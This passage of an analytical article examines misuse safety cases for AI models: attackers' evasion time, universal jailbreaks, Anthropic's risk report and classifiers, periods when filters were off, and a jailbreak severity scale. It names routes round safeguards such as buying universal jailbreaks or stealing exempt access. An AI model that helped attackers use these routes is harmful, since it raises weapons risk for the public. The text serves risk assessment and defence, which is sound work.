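When a project needs only a few answers, the delay is too short to discourage many attackers. If the example project needs two requests, each taking 0.8 days of evasion, it grows from 0.4 days to two, and the share of attackers who last long enough falls only from 99% to 94%. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify when there are many routes to harm, because no list of requests can represent them all. They suggest testing a route that is especially easy or close to harmless work, reasoning that attackers who fail there would probably fail elsewhere.

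The "no assistant" baseline is also a problem because it excludes only this developer's assistant. If a poorly guarded rival model lets attackers finish in 15 days, the guarded model's uplift falls to zero, even though the public is in more danger. Anthropic tries to address this by assessing both how much risk its models add to the risk from other companies and how much risk there would be if every company had similar models and safeguards.

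To support the claim that safeguards will stay in place, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's own commitments and the unlikelihood that an outsider would remove the safeguards. Neither covers an oversight inside the company. For example, Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors for eleven months, and The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access.

### Whether developers have used it

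No AI company seems to have published a safety case of this kind for a real product, with a curve for evasion time and a figure for expected harm. A month before Clymer and colleagues' paper, Google DeepMind said in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that it aimed to write safety cases for misuse.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the closest equivalent. It goes through the ways an attacker could get persistent help with a chemical or biological weapon, such as finding or buying a universal jailbreak, or stealing an exempt customer's access. Anthropic concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk of this kind is "very low but not negligible". This conclusion is a judgement, not a calculation of expected harm.

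The report does repeat one earlier estimate that involves time. Anthropic had expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is an average, and for a long project the longest period of availability matters more. If the available days were evenly spread, an attacker who needed ten of them would have to continue for 50 to 100 days. But one day in ten is about 36 days a year, and if those came in a single stretch, the attacker could finish in the first ten.

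Anthropic reported that it knew of no such public jailbreak since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025, but that fixing the jailbreaks it learned of privately had taken longer than it had hoped. It didn't say how long, so readers can't compare its response time with the one-month limit in the safety case. Anthropic had also given lower priority to reviewing conversations after the fact, one way to discover unreported jailbreaks, because the results weren't useful enough to act on. In June 2026 it began keeping Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

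For cybersecurity, Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale that includes some of the same factors but doesn't measure time. Each jailbreak gets four scores: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort each attack still needs, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The last two resemble the effort per use and the initial effort in $E(r)$. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which staff may raise but not lower. A company can use the scale to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but not to estimate how many attackers would give up.
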